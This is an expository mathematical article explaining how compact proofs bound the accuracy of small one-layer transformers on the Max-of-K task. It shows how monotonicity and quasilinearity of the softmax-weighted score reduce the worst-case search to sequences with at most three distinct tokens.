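# Reducing worst-case search over input sequences using monotonicity and convexity of softmax

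## What is being proved, and why are there so many sequences to check?

A transformer, the kind of neural network used in almost all current language models, takes a sequence of symbols, called tokens, and computes an output from them. Researchers usually judge such a network by running it on a sample of inputs. This gives a good estimate of performance on typical inputs, but it can easily miss a rare group on which the network fails. A proof of accuracy has to account for every input, and even a very small network can have a huge number of them. A vocabulary of 64 tokens yields 64<sup>4</sup> = 16,777,216 sequences of length 4 and 64<sup>20</sup> = 2<sup>120</sup>, or about 1.3 × 10<sup>36</sup>, sequences of length 20.

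Nobody can run a network 2<sup>120</sup> times. For some transformers, a proof needs far fewer cases, because the step that combines the tokens (softmax attention) is a weighted average whose weights rise with certain scores. The sequences on which this average is worst have a simple form, so checking those is enough. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) works this idea out in full for small transformers that output the largest number in a sequence.

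The task is called Max-of-K. The input is a sequence of K whole numbers between 0 and 63, each of them one token, and the correct answer is the largest, the maximum token. One line of ordinary code can do this, but formal verification takes so much work that engineers have verified very few large software projects, none of them comparable to a large transformer. Gross and colleagues therefore picked the simplest setting in which they could test whether anyone can reason about a trained model with less computation than running it on every possible input. They worked mainly with K = 4, the largest length at which they could still run the model on every sequence for comparison. Training used 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5 percent of the possible ones, so the accuracy in question is mostly accuracy on sequences not used in training.

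### From numbers to an answer

*Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives exact pseudocode for the whole architecture, but the small model needs only a few of the steps. The model has a learned vector (a list of 32 numbers) for each token in the vocabulary and another for each position in the sequence. These vectors are called embeddings. The model adds each token's vector to the vector for its position. Position vectors let a transformer distinguish different orders of the same tokens. Max-of-K doesn't need this, since the largest of four numbers is the same in any order, so anything the position vectors contribute is a possible source of error.

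Attention comes next. From the vector at the current position the model computes a query vector, and from the vector at every position it computes a key vector and a value vector. The inner product of the query with a key, divided by the square root of the vectors' length, is the attention score of that position. Softmax turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into attention weights:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

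The weights are positive and sum to one, and attention outputs the average of the value vectors under these weights. If one score goes up, that position gains weight and all the others lose some. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. A position whose score is 1 higher than another's gets e (about 2.72) times as much weight.

In transformers that process text from left to right, a position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. This restriction has no effect here because the model gives its answer from the last position, which can attend to the whole sequence. The token in that position, called the query token, determines the query vector and is also one of the K tokens among which the model divides its attention.

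A final matrix, the unembedding, converts the vector at the last position into 64 numbers, the logits, one for each possible answer. The model's answer is the token with the largest logit. For a wrong answer $t^*$ the logit difference is

$$\Delta\ell_{t^*} = \ell_{t^*} - \ell_{t_{\max}},$$

and the model is correct on a sequence when this is negative for every one of the 63 wrong answers. (With the full vocabulary as possible output, a model can also name a number that does not occur in the sequence at all.)

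Gross and colleagues used a simplified transformer with one layer and a single attention head (one set of query, key and value matrices). It has no MLP (the feed-forward block that normally follows attention), no layer normalization (a rescaling of the vectors between steps) and no bias terms. At width 32, it has 8,320 learned numbers. They trained 151 such models from different random seeds. Mean accuracy over all 16,777,216 sequences was 0.9992, with a standard deviation of 0.0015 across models, so a model gets about 13,400 sequences wrong on average.

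### Two paths and five matrices

The attention head adds its result to the vector already at the last position, so the logits are the sum of contributions from two paths. The direct path runs from the query token's embedding straight to the unembedding, and the attention path runs through the head. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analysed small transformers in this way and showed that the attention path divides into two circuits. The QK circuit (for query and key) determines where the attention goes, and the OV circuit (for output and value) determines how an attended token affects the logits. With the attention weights held fixed, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. The softmax is the only source of nonlinearity in a one-layer model of this kind, so it is the main difficulty for a proof.

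A further split separates tokens from positions. The attention score of a position is the sum of a term for the token there and a term for the position itself. The position's contribution to the logits is also a token term plus a position term. Together with the direct path, this makes five terms. Each comes from a matrix product that one can compute once and then use as a lookup table. The names list the matrices being multiplied: E for the token embedding, P for the positions, Q, K, V and O for the matrices of the attention head, and U for the unembedding.

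| Matrix | Size at K = 4 | What one entry gives |
|---|---|---|
| EQKE | 64 × 64 | the score that a query token gives to a token |
| EQKP | 64 × 4 | the score that a query token gives to a position |
| EVOU | 64 × 64 | what an attended token adds to the logit of an answer |
| PVOU | 4 × 64 | what an attended position adds to the logit of an answer |
| EU | 64 × 64 | what the query token adds to the logit of an answer by the direct path |

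For a sequence with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_K$ the whole model then fits on two lines:

$$z_i = \left(\mathrm{EQKE}_{t_{\text{query}},\,t_i} + \mathrm{EQKP}_{t_{\text{query}},\,i}\right)/\sqrt{32}$$

$$\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha_i \left(\mathrm{EVOU}_{t_i} + \mathrm{PVOU}_i\right) + \mathrm{EU}_{t_{\text{query}}}$$

To build these tables, Gross and colleagues fold the average of the position vectors into the token embeddings, so EQKP and PVOU contain only each position's departure from the average. (On the query side they can fold in the last position's whole vector, because the query token always comes last.) This keeps the two position matrices small, so using their worst-case values in a proof loosens the bound only slightly.

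EQKE and EVOU account for nearly all of the trained models' behavior. The score in EQKE hardly depends on the query token. After division by √32, it rises by 1.236 on average each time the attended token increases by one, so a number gets about 3.4 times the attention weight of the number just below it. EVOU's large entries are on the diagonal, where the attended token and the output token are the same, and off-diagonal entries are on average 21.68 lower. The models therefore copy the token they attend to, so attention to a 50 raises the logit for 50. Copying is also common in one-layer models trained on text, where Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of 12 heads copy to a significant degree.

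The remaining matrices matter little. Scaled entries of EQKP average 0.31, and when Gross and colleagues set that matrix to zero, mean accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993. Entries of EU have a magnitude of about 2.5.

So the models attend more to larger tokens and copy what they attend to, though not perfectly. For tokens up to about 6, the diagonal of EVOU is not reliably the largest entry in its row, but sequences containing only such small numbers make up little more than one in ten thousand of the total. Near ties are a more general problem. At the average rate of 1.236 per step, in the sequence 49, 50, 49, 49, the 50 gets about 53 percent of the attention and the three 49s together get the other 47 percent.

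### The form of the theorem

None of the proofs takes this description of the models as a premise. It serves as a guide to which calculations are worth doing. Each proof has two components, a program C and an argument Q. The program takes the weights of a model and returns a number. The argument, which Gross and colleagues wrote out on paper, establishes that for any weights at all this number does not exceed the model's true accuracy:

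$$C(\mathcal{M}') \;\le\; \Pr_{\mathbf{t}}\left[\mathcal{M}'(\mathbf{t}) = \max_i t_i\right] \quad \text{for every model } \mathcal{M}' \text{ of this architecture,}$$

where $\mathbf{t}$ is a sequence drawn uniformly from all those possible. One then runs C on the trained model, obtains a number b, and concludes that the model's accuracy is at least b. A model that worked by some other mechanism would do no harm to the validity of the result. The program would probably return a low number for it, perhaps zero, and the low number would still be a correct lower bound.

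Strictly, the guarantee holds only for an idealized version of the model that computes without rounding, because Q is an argument about real numbers, while C and the model run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. Extending the guarantee to the actual model would require bounding the rounding error in C and the effect of rounding on the model's accuracy, then subtracting both bounds from b. Gross and colleagues think that existing methods for verifying numerical programs can do this, but they left it to later work.

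The complete proof is Q together with a record of every step in the run of C, since a sceptic would have to check those steps too. Q is a fixed piece of text, and even the list of the model's parameters is much longer than any reasonable Q. The run of C is longer still, so its length serves as the proof length. Gross and colleagues measure this length in two ways: by how fast it grows with the vocabulary, the sequence length and the width, and by a count of floating-point operations. They got the count by running their code on dummy arrays that record only their shapes and tally the arithmetic. Treating running time as proof length assumes a proof system in which checking takes time proportional to length, such as standard set theory.

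Gross told Filan (2025), in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that a compact proof is one that is quick to check, not counting the time someone spends studying the network to find it. Proof length can therefore be used to measure how well people understand a model, which was a large part of the motivation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, compared four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science and judged compact proofs promising on those grounds.

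Length alone is not enough to judge a proof, because a program that returns zero for every model is very short and still valid. The second measure is tightness, the proven accuracy b divided by the true accuracy, which is 1 when the proof establishes the full true accuracy.

The brute-force proof has a tightness of exactly 1. Its program C runs the model on every sequence, counts the correct answers and divides by the number of sequences. Q is then trivial, because the number C returns is the accuracy by definition. The method doesn't depend on how the model works internally, and would work as well for any other network with finitely many inputs. The compute it needs grows in proportion to $v^{K+1}Kd$, for a vocabulary of size v and vectors of width d, because it runs the model on each of the $v^K$ sequences.

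Brute force is practical at K = 4, where Gross told Filan that it takes a minute or a minute and a half. But each additional token in the sequence multiplies the number of runs by 64. Gross and colleagues estimate that at K = 20, though the model would still be tiny, brute force would need about 2<sup>148</sup> operations. That is roughly 2<sup>70</sup> times the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020.

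Stopping early does not help much. One can run the model on half the sequences and count the other half as wrong, which gives a valid bound of about one half for half the computation. Gross told Filan that this linear relationship between computation and the bound is the baseline for a proof that involves no understanding of the model. Doing better requires treating many sequences as a single case. The proof divides the inputs into groups, finds the worst result that any member of a group could produce, and counts the whole group as correct only if that result is correct. Such a bound also carries over to other input distributions, since one can reweight the groups without changing the rest of the argument. Grouping saves computation only if one can find the worst member of a group without running them all.

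## Why does softmax put the worst case at an extreme?

Whatever the sequence, attention outputs a weighted average, and a weighted average can never leave the range of the numbers that go into it. Gross and colleagues begin their argument with this fact. Take any values $v_1, \dots, v_K$ and any weights $w_1, \dots, w_K$ between 0 and 1 that sum to one, and call the smallest value $v_{\text{low}}$ and the largest $v_{\text{high}}$. Then

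$$v_{\text{low}} \;\le\; w_1 v_1 + \dots + w_K v_K \;\le\; v_{\text{high}}.$$

The proof takes one line. Because the weights sum to one, subtracting the smallest value from the average is the same as subtracting it from each term:

$$(w_1 v_1 + \dots + w_K v_K) - v_{\text{low}} = w_1 (v_1 - v_{\text{low}}) + \dots + w_K (v_K - v_{\text{low}}) \ge 0.$$

Every term on the right is a product of two nonnegative numbers. The upper bound follows from the same argument, using the largest value. The average reaches this bound when all the weight is on a largest value, so the worst of all conceivable weightings is an extreme one, and we can find it by checking only K values.

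For Max-of-K, this bound is valid but useless. The trained models copy what they attend to, so in the sequence 10, 20, 50, 30, full attention to the 30 would raise the logit for the wrong answer, 30, about 21.7 above the logit for 50. The theorem permits that weighting, so the proof has to count the sequence as wrong. The same happens to practically every sequence with two different numbers in it, leaving only the 64 sequences that repeat a single number four times. Gross and colleagues give the resulting bound as 0 percent.

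But the theorem allows weightings the model never produces. In that sequence, the 50 gets many billions of times as much attention as the 30. The model produces at most 64<sup>K</sup> weightings, one for each sequence, and a useful bound has to stay close to those without listing them.

### The sequence score

To do this, one needs a formula that contains both the values and the attention scores. Fix the query token, the maximum token and one wrong answer $t^*$. Three quantities then describe everything that matters about the other tokens and their positions:

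$$v_t = \mathrm{EVOU}_{t,t^*} - \mathrm{EVOU}_{t,t_{\max}}, \qquad a_t = \frac{\mathrm{EQKE}_{t_{\text{query}},t}}{\sqrt{32}}, \qquad b_i = \frac{\mathrm{EQKP}_{t_{\text{query}},i}}{\sqrt{32}}.$$

The first is the token's push towards the wrong answer, the second is its attention score, and the third is the attention score of the position. Gross and colleagues define the sequence score as

$$s = \frac{\sum_i v_{t_i}\, e^{a_{t_i} + b_i}}{\sum_i e^{a_{t_i} + b_i}}.$$

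This is the part of the logit difference that comes from the attended tokens. High scores are bad because they favour $t^*$, and negative scores are good. In the trained models, $v$ is about −21.7 for the maximum token and about +21.7 for $t^*$, and it averages near zero for the rest.

The full logit difference has two more parts. The direct path adds a constant once the query token, the maximum token and $t^*$ are fixed. The positions add a small amount through PVOU, and the proof replaces this amount with its worst value. Neither part changes which sequence in the group has the highest $s$, so the worst-case search can focus on $s$.

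We write $u_t = e^{a_t}$ for the exponentiated score of token $t$. Since $e^{a_t + b_i} = u_t e^{b_i}$, position $i$ multiplies the weight of whatever token is in it by $e^{b_i}$.

### Monotonicity

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, write an attention weight in a form from which one can read off how it responds to the scores:

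$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne i} e^{z_j - z_i}}.$$

If $z_i$ increases, every exponential in this denominator shrinks, so $\alpha_i$ rises. In the matching formula for any other position $j$, only the term $e^{z_i - z_j}$ changes, and it grows, so $\alpha_j$ falls. All the weights except $\alpha_i$ shrink by the same factor, so their ratios to one another stay the same.

*On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* (Gao and Pavel, 2017) shows that when several scores change at once, multiplying each position's change in score by its change in weight and adding up the products never gives a negative total. A single position can still lose weight while its own score rises, if another score rises more.

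For the sequence score, differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial z_i} = \alpha_i \left(v_{t_i} - s\right).$$

Raising a token's attention score $z_i$ increases the average push towards the wrong answer, $s$, if the token's own push, $v_{t_i}$, is above $s$, and decreases it if $v_{t_i}$ is below $s$. As $z_i$ grows, $s$ moves towards $v_{t_i}$ without reaching it, so the direction never reverses. If we know only that $z_i$ lies in some interval, the worst case is therefore at one end of the interval.

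Replacing one token by another changes both $v$ and $a$, and the two changes can have opposite effects. The preceding argument considers only changes in attention, so it is not enough for a proof.

### An example with one free position

Suppose the maximum token has $v = -10$ and an exponentiated score of 10. One other position is free, and three tokens, x, y and z, could stand in it. (The numbers are invented, and the position scores are zero.) With z in the free position, for instance, the sequence score is

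$$s = \frac{10 \cdot (-10) + 5 \cdot (-1)}{10 + 5} = -7.00.$$

| Token in the free position | v | Exponentiated score | Its attention weight | Sequence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 8 | 0.1 | 1.0% | −9.82 |
| y | 2 | 3 | 23.1% | −7.23 |
| z | −1 | 5 | 33.3% | −7.00 |

Token z does the most harm. Its $v$ is negative, so on its own it favours the right answer, but far less than the maximum token does, and it gets a third of the attention. Token x strongly favours the wrong answer but gets hardly any attention. In this example, ranking the tokens by $v$ gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by harm.

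A rearrangement shows what counts. Without the free position the score would be $s_0 = -10$, and a token with value $v$ and attention weight $\alpha$ raises it by

$$s - s_0 = \alpha\,(v - s_0).$$

This is 0.0099 × 18 ≈ 0.18 for x, 0.231 × 12 ≈ 2.77 for y, and 0.333 × 9 ≈ 3.00 for z. Gross and colleagues likewise note that the worst choice for a position may be a token that is "less bad", if it draws enough attention away from the correct one.

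The trained models have the same feature. Take 50 as the maximum, 30 as the wrong answer, and again one free position. A 30 there has a $v$ of about +21.7, but its exponentiated score is smaller than that of the 50 by a factor of roughly 5 × 10<sup>10</sup>, so the sequence score stays at about −21.7. A 49 has a $v$ near zero and gets 29 percent as much weight as the 50, which brings the score up to about −16.8. The token that does most to help the answer 30 is 49. (It does still more for the answer 49, where the score is about −11.9. A proof has to check every wrong answer, and the worst token can differ from one to the next.)

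One could also bound the worst case using only monotonicity and the range of $v$, taking the worst value and the worst attention score separately. In the invented example, this means a hypothetical token with the $v$ of x and the exponentiated score of z, which gives (−100 + 40)/15 = −4.00. This bound is valid and much better than the +8 from the weighted-average theorem, but it is still 3 above the true worst case because no token has both of those numbers. A tight bound has to consider each token's value and attention score together.

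### A ratio of two linear functions

Now let the free position hold a blend of two tokens, a share $1-\theta$ of x and a share $\theta$ of z. No real sequence contains such a blend, except at $\theta = 0$ and $\theta = 1$. The blend applies to the terms in the numerator and the denominator of $s$, so it mixes exponentiated scores and not the attention scores themselves. Both numerator and denominator are then straight-line functions of $\theta$:

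$$s(\theta) = \frac{N_0 + N_1\theta}{D_0 + D_1\theta}, \qquad s'(\theta) = \frac{N_1 D_0 - N_0 D_1}{(D_0 + D_1\theta)^2}.$$

The derivative of $s$ has a positive denominator and a numerator that does not depend on $\theta$, so its sign never changes. Therefore $s$ increases, decreases or stays constant from one end to the other, and in each case its largest value is at an end. Between x and z, the numerator of $s$ goes from −99.2 to −105 and the denominator from 10.1 to 15, and $s$ increases from −9.82 to −8.14 at the halfway point and −7.00 at z.

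With three tokens, the possible blends form a triangle whose corners are the pure choices x, y and z. From any blend inside the triangle, we can move to an edge along a straight line on which $s$ does not fall, and then along that edge to a corner in the same way. The same argument works with more tokens, where the figure has more corners.

This is a textbook property. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, list the ratio of two linear functions, on the region where the denominator is positive, as a standard example of a quasilinear function. A function $f$ is quasiconvex if, for every threshold $c$, the points with $f \le c$ form a convex set, meaning a set that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. It is quasilinear if both $f$ and $-f$ are quasiconvex. For $s$ the check is easy. The denominator is a sum of exponentials and so always positive, which means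 that $s \le c$ holds exactly when

$$\text{numerator} - c \cdot \text{denominator} \le 0.$$

The left side is linear in the blend, so if the inequality holds at every corner it holds everywhere in between.

Quasiconvexity is weaker than convexity. A convex function lies on or below the straight line joining any two points of its graph. For a quasiconvex function Boyd and Vandenberghe give what they call a modified Jensen inequality, which only requires that no point in between exceeds the higher of the two ends:

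$$f(\theta x + (1-\theta) y) \le \max\{f(x), f(y)\}, \qquad 0 \le \theta \le 1.$$

The sequence score $s$ satisfies the weaker condition but can fail the stronger one. Halfway between x and z, $s$ is −8.14, which is above the straight line's value of −8.41. The weaker condition is enough for a worst-case search.

A sum of quasiconvex functions need not be quasiconvex, but adding a constant to a quasiconvex function keeps it quasiconvex. It therefore matters that the direct path contributes a constant within each group and that the proof replaces the positions' contribution with a constant.

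### What "convexity" means here

Softmax is neither convex nor concave, so the phrase "the convexity of softmax", which Gross and colleagues use to explain the reduction, is not literally accurate. With two scores, softmax is the logistic function of their difference, an S-shaped curve that bends upwards while the weight is below one half and downwards once it is above. Wei and colleagues therefore had to construct a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound for softmax in order to use convex optimization on networks containing it.

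The terminology adds to the confusion, since "softmax" is also a name for another function, log-sum-exp:

$$\log\left(e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right).$$

Log-sum-exp is convex, and Boyd and Vandenberghe list it under both that name and "softmax". It returns a single number close to the largest score, whereas the softmax in a transformer returns K weights. Gao and Pavel warn readers about the double use of the name and show that the weights are the gradient of log-sum-exp. Each weight is therefore the rate at which log-sum-exp grows with the corresponding score. The monotonicity of softmax for several scores at once follows from the convexity of log-sum-exp.

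Gross and colleagues use "convexity" by analogy with how people solve optimization problems. One way to look for the worst input is to make small changes, such as replacing one token or swapping two positions, and keep any change that makes the result worse. In a convex problem, an input that no small change can make worse is the worst input overall. The original problem over token sequences has no such guarantee, so they look for a modified problem that does. They call their use of the word "purely descriptive" and write out every theorem in full, so the proof doesn't depend on softmax being convex in the textbook sense.

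### The general scheme

The modified problem is a relaxation, meaning that it has more inputs than the original and its worst case is easier to find. Gross and colleagues state the scheme for any performance measure $f$, such as one that is 1 when the model is correct and 0 otherwise. The proof splits the inputs into groups and treats each group as follows.

1. Map every input $\mathbf{t}$ in the group to one or more relaxed inputs, which need not be real sequences.
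2. Define a function $h$ on the relaxed inputs that never flatters the model. For every real input, at least one of its relaxed inputs $\mathbf{r}$ must satisfy $h(\mathbf{r}) \le f(\mathbf{t})$, where $f(\mathbf{t})$ is the model's performance on that input.
3. Find a small set $B$ of relaxed inputs, the boundary.
4. Prove that if $h$ is at least $b$ on all of $B$, it is at least $b$ on every relaxed input.

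The computer then evaluates $h$ on $B$ alone. If the result is never below $b$, the model's performance is at least $b$ on every real input in the group.

Both results in this section fit the scheme. For the weighted-average theorem, the relaxed inputs are all the ways to distribute attention over the tokens of a sequence, and the boundary consists of those that put all of it on one token. For the ratio of linear functions, the relaxed inputs are blends of tokens, and the boundary consists of the corners. The second relaxation is much tighter because it keeps each token's attention score paired with its value.

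Gross and colleagues set three requirements for a relaxation of the attention weights. It must contain every weighting that can occur. Its worst case must still, in some sense, put the most weight on the most extreme tokens. And a computer must be able to find that worst case efficiently. The weighted-average theorem meets all three, so they are not enough to make a bound useful. The relaxation must also exclude most weightings that cannot occur.

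The proof of step 4 is part of the written argument Q, which is what Gross and colleagues mean when they say they "optimize by hand". An ordinary optimizer works at run time, stepping repeatedly towards the worst point for each new problem. That would be possible for functions like $s$ too, since Agrawal and Boyd note that many quasiconvex problems, though not convex, can be solved by bisection as a series of convex problems. But every step would add to the proof length, and the optimizer would have to run again for each of the 151 models. A theorem about all possible weights needs proving only once. It can't identify the worst corner, which depends on the weights, but it narrows the candidates to a short list. The program C then evaluates each candidate using the trained model's numbers and takes the worst.

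Checking only the corners saves nothing when a single position is free, because the corners are the individual tokens, which would all be tried anyway. The saving comes when several positions are free. Suppose the maximum is 50, it occurs once, and the query token is some smaller number. At K = 4, that leaves two free positions with 50 possible tokens each, or 2,500 ways to fill them. At K = 20, it leaves eighteen free positions and about 4 × 10<sup>30</sup> ways to fill them. If the worst case always has the same token in every free position (a pure sequence), it is enough to check 50 choices of token at either length, leaving aside token order.

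## Why is it enough to test sequences with at most three distinct tokens?

With two free positions instead of one, there are six ways to fill them with the invented tokens x, y and z. The maximum still has $v = -10$ and an exponentiated score of 10, and the position scores are still zero, so only the choice of tokens matters.

| Tokens in the two free positions | Sequence score |
|---|---|
| x, x | −9.65 |
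| x, y | −7.11 |
| x, z | −6.90 |
| y, y | −5.50 |
| y, z | −5.50 |
| z, z | −5.50 |

Each mixture scores between the two fillings that repeat one of its tokens. The mixture of x and y, at −7.11, is worse for the model than two copies of x and better than two copies of y. Anyone searching for the worst case can therefore skip the mixture after testing both repeated fillings.

Gross and colleagues prove that this holds for any numbers and any length. They call a sequence pure if it has at most three distinct tokens: the maximum, the query token and, optionally, one other token smaller than the maximum. Among pure sequences with the same maximum and query token, only the third token can vary. With a vocabulary of 64, there are at most 64<sup>3</sup> = 262,144 ways to choose the three tokens, regardless of sequence length.

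### The theorem

The result is Theorem 7 in their paper. Let $F$ be the set of fixed positions, which contains the last position and every position that holds the maximum. All other positions are free, and each of them may hold any token from a set $S$ of tokens smaller than the maximum. Three sums describe the situation:

$$c = \sum_{i \in F} v_{t_i} u_{t_i} e^{b_i}, \qquad d = \sum_{i \in F} u_{t_i} e^{b_i}, \qquad f = \sum_{i \notin F} e^{b_i}.$$

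The fixed positions contribute $c$ to the numerator of the sequence score and $d$ to its denominator. This notation follows the paper, so $d$ is not the width of the model here. The sum $f$ is the total weight of the free positions before tokens are assigned to them. When the position scores are zero, $f$ is the number of free positions.

If the same token $x$ stands in every free position, the score is

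$$s(x) = \frac{c + f u_x v_x}{d + f u_x}.$$

For every sequence with this fixed part and with free positions filled from $S$, the theorem gives

$$\min_{x \in S} s(x) \;\le\; s \;\le\; \max_{x \in S} s(x).$$

The highest and lowest scores each occur when all free positions hold the same token. The theorem holds for any values $v$, scores $a$ and $b$, and set $S$, so it can be part of the written argument Q.

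Gross and colleagues head the theorem with the statement that softmax is "convex over token counts". To see what this means, collect the free positions that hold the same token, and let $p_t$ be the total of $e^{b_i}$ over the free positions that hold token $t$. These totals are never negative, and together they add up to $f$. The score becomes

$$s = \frac{c + \sum_t p_t\, u_t v_t}{d + \sum_t p_t\, u_t},$$

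which is a ratio of two linear functions of the $p_t$. A ratio of this kind is highest at a corner, and at a corner one token has the whole of $f$ while the others have nothing. The corners are therefore the pure sequences. Anyone who accepts the corner argument for blends of tokens already has a proof of the theorem.

The proof in the paper takes another route. It deals only with real sequences and changes one token at a time.

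### Making a sequence purer

Suppose one free position $i$ holds $x$ and another free position $j$ holds $y$, where $x$ and $y$ can now be any two tokens in $S$. With the rest of the sequence fixed, let $N_0$ and $D_0$ be the other positions' total contributions to the numerator and denominator. By Lemma 8, the score of this sequence, $s_{xy}$, lies between $s_{xx}$, the score with $x$ in both positions, and $s_{yy}$, the score with $y$ in both.

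With $\beta_i = e^{b_i}$ and $\beta_j = e^{b_j}$, the scores to compare are

$$s_{xy} = \frac{N_0 + \beta_i u_x v_x + \beta_j u_y v_y}{D_0 + \beta_i u_x + \beta_j u_y}, \qquad s_{xx} = \frac{N_0 + (\beta_i + \beta_j) u_x v_x}{D_0 + (\beta_i + \beta_j) u_x}.$$

Only the sign of the difference $s_{xx} - s_{xy}$ matters, so we can multiply it by both denominators, which are positive. Most of the terms then cancel, and every term that remains contains $\beta_j$:

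$$\operatorname{sign}(s_{xx} - s_{xy}) = \operatorname{sign}(\beta_j\, G),$$

$$G = D_0 (u_x v_x - u_y v_y) - N_0 (u_x - u_y) + (\beta_i + \beta_j)\, u_x u_y (v_x - v_y).$$

For $s_{yy} - s_{xy}$ the calculation is the same with the roles of $x$ and $y$, and of $i$ and $j$, exchanged. Exchanging $x$ and $y$ turns each of the three terms of $G$ into its negative, so

$$\operatorname{sign}(s_{yy} - s_{xy}) = \operatorname{sign}(-\beta_i\, G).$$

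Since $\beta_i$ and $\beta_j$ are both positive, if $G$ is positive, changing the $y$ to an $x$ raises the score and changing the $x$ to a $y$ lowers it. If $G$ is negative, both effects are reversed, and if $G$ is zero, all three scores are equal. In each case $s_{xy}$ lies between the other two scores or equals them. For the invented tokens x and y with two free positions, $G$ is −52 − 290 + 3.6 = −338.4, which agrees with the table, where the second x lowers the score and the second y raises it.

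The argument for two positions extends to all of them. There are only finitely many fillings, so at least one has the highest score. Suppose such a filling still contains two different tokens, $x$ and $y$. If $G$ were not zero, replacing one of them with the other would raise the score, which is impossible because it is already the highest. So $G$ is zero, and we can turn the $y$ into an $x$ without changing the score. We can repeat this until only one distinct token is left. The argument for the lowest score is identical.

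At this point Gross and colleagues write that the extreme sequences must be pure. Strictly speaking, this is too strong, because in the table the mixture of y and z is exactly as bad as two copies of either. The theorem requires only that some pure sequence reach the extreme, and one always does.

### Ranking the pure sequences

Which pure sequence is the worst? Lemma 9 answers this by comparing $s(x)$ with $s(y)$ directly. After multiplication by the positive denominators, the difference is

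$$(c + f u_x v_x)(d + f u_y) - (c + f u_y v_y)(d + f u_x).$$

The product $cd$ cancels and every other term contains $f$, which is positive and can be divided out. What is left determines the order:

$$\operatorname{cmp}(x, y) = \operatorname{sign}\Big( d\,(u_x v_x - u_y v_y) - c\,(u_x - u_y) + f\, u_x u_y (v_x - v_y) \Big).$$

If this is positive, a sequence full of $x$ is worse for the model than one full of $y$. The term with $d$ compares how strongly the two tokens push towards the wrong answer, counting both value and attention. The term with $c$ compares attention alone. Normally the fixed tokens favour the right answer, so $c$ is negative and this term tends to make the token that takes more attention away from them worse for the model. The last term compares the values and grows with the number of free positions.

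With two free positions, this expression is the same as $G$ because all the other positions are fixed. The two must match, since the token that would improve the score by replacing the other also gives the better score when the two pure sequences are compared.

The rule cmp ranks tokens consistently because it compares two numbers, $s(x)$ and $s(y)$. It can't produce a cycle in which $x$ beats $y$, $y$ beats a third token, and the third token beats $x$, as some rules for comparing pairs can. Gross and colleagues record this as a corollary. It follows that $S$ always has a worst token, possibly several tied ones.

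The statement of Theorem 7 prints this formula with an extra factor $u_x u_y$ (written as $e^{a_x + a_y}$) on both $v_x$ and $v_y$ in the last term, although the same factor already stands in front of the bracket. The calculation in the proof of Lemma 9 gives the form above, and a simple test confirms it. Adding the same constant to every token's attention score doesn't change a softmax, so it must not change the ranking either. Doing so multiplies all three terms in the form above by the same amount, but makes the last term in the printed form grow faster than the others.

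The repeated factor can reverse a result. For y against z with one free position, the three terms are 110, −200 and 45. Their sum is −45, so z is worse, which matches the scores of −7.00 for z and −7.23 for y. The repeated factor would turn the 45 into 675, making the sum positive and y appear worse. This error doesn't affect the bounds that Gross and colleagues report for this proof, because their program computes a score for each candidate token and checks all of them instead of using the comparison.

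### A shorter proof

The sign calculations are correct, but they don't make very clear why one token should be the best choice for every position. A different proof, which is not in the paper, makes this easier to see by using a technique from fractional programming, the branch of optimization that deals with ratios.

Dinkelbach (1967), in *On Nonlinear Fractional Programming*, based an algorithm on this device and credited the underlying theorem to a paper that Jagannathan had published the year before. Ibaraki, Ishii and colleagues (1976), in *Algorithms for Quadratic Fractional Programming Problems*, state it for maximization. Suppose the denominator is always positive. Then the largest value of a ratio is $\lambda_0$ exactly when the largest value of

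$$\text{numerator} - \lambda_0 \cdot \text{denominator}$$

is zero. The device also works when there are only finitely many options. Matsui, Saruwatari and Shigeno (1992), in *An Analysis of Dinkelbach's Algorithm for 0-1 Fractional Programming Problems*, apply it to problems in which every variable is 0 or 1. Filling the free positions is a problem of this type, with one variable for each pair of a position and a token, equal to 1 if the position holds that token.

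Let $s^*$ be the highest score that any filling from $S$ reaches, and let $N$ and $D$ be the numerator and denominator of some filling. Because $D$ is positive, $N - s^* D$ is zero for the fillings that reach the highest score and negative for all others. Written out, it is

$$N - s^* D = (c - s^* d) + \sum_{i \notin F} e^{b_i}\, u_{t_i} (v_{t_i} - s^*).$$

In the original ratio, the effect of a token depends on what stands in all the other positions, because the tokens share one denominator. Here each free position has its own term. Choose a token $m$ in $S$ for which

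$$u_t\,(v_t - s^*)$$

is as large as possible. The factor $e^{b_i}$ is positive and doesn't depend on the token, so $m$ gives the largest possible term in every free position.

Filling all of them with $m$ makes $N - s^* D$ at least as large as any other filling does. Some filling reaches $s^*$, and for that filling $N - s^* D$ is zero, so with $m$ it is at least zero. It is also at most zero, because no filling scores higher than $s^*$. It is therefore zero, so the pure sequence made with $m$ reaches the highest score. Reversing the inequalities gives the proof for the lowest score.

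We can check this against the table at the start of the section, where $s^*$ is −5.5 and the fixed part $c - s^* d$ is −100 + 55 = −45. Each copy of x adds 0.1 × 13.5 = 1.35, each y adds 3 × 7.5 = 22.5, and each z adds 5 × 4.5 = 22.5. Two copies of y, two copies of z, or one of each bring the total to exactly zero, and these are the three fillings tied at −5.50. The mixture of x and y totals only −21.15.

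The quantity $u_t(v_t - s^*)$ measures the harm a token does when the score is at its worst value, $s^*$. It is the attention the token receives, $u_t$, multiplied by how far the token's push towards the wrong answer, $v_t$, exceeds $s^*$. The proof relies on $s^*$ existing but does not use its value.

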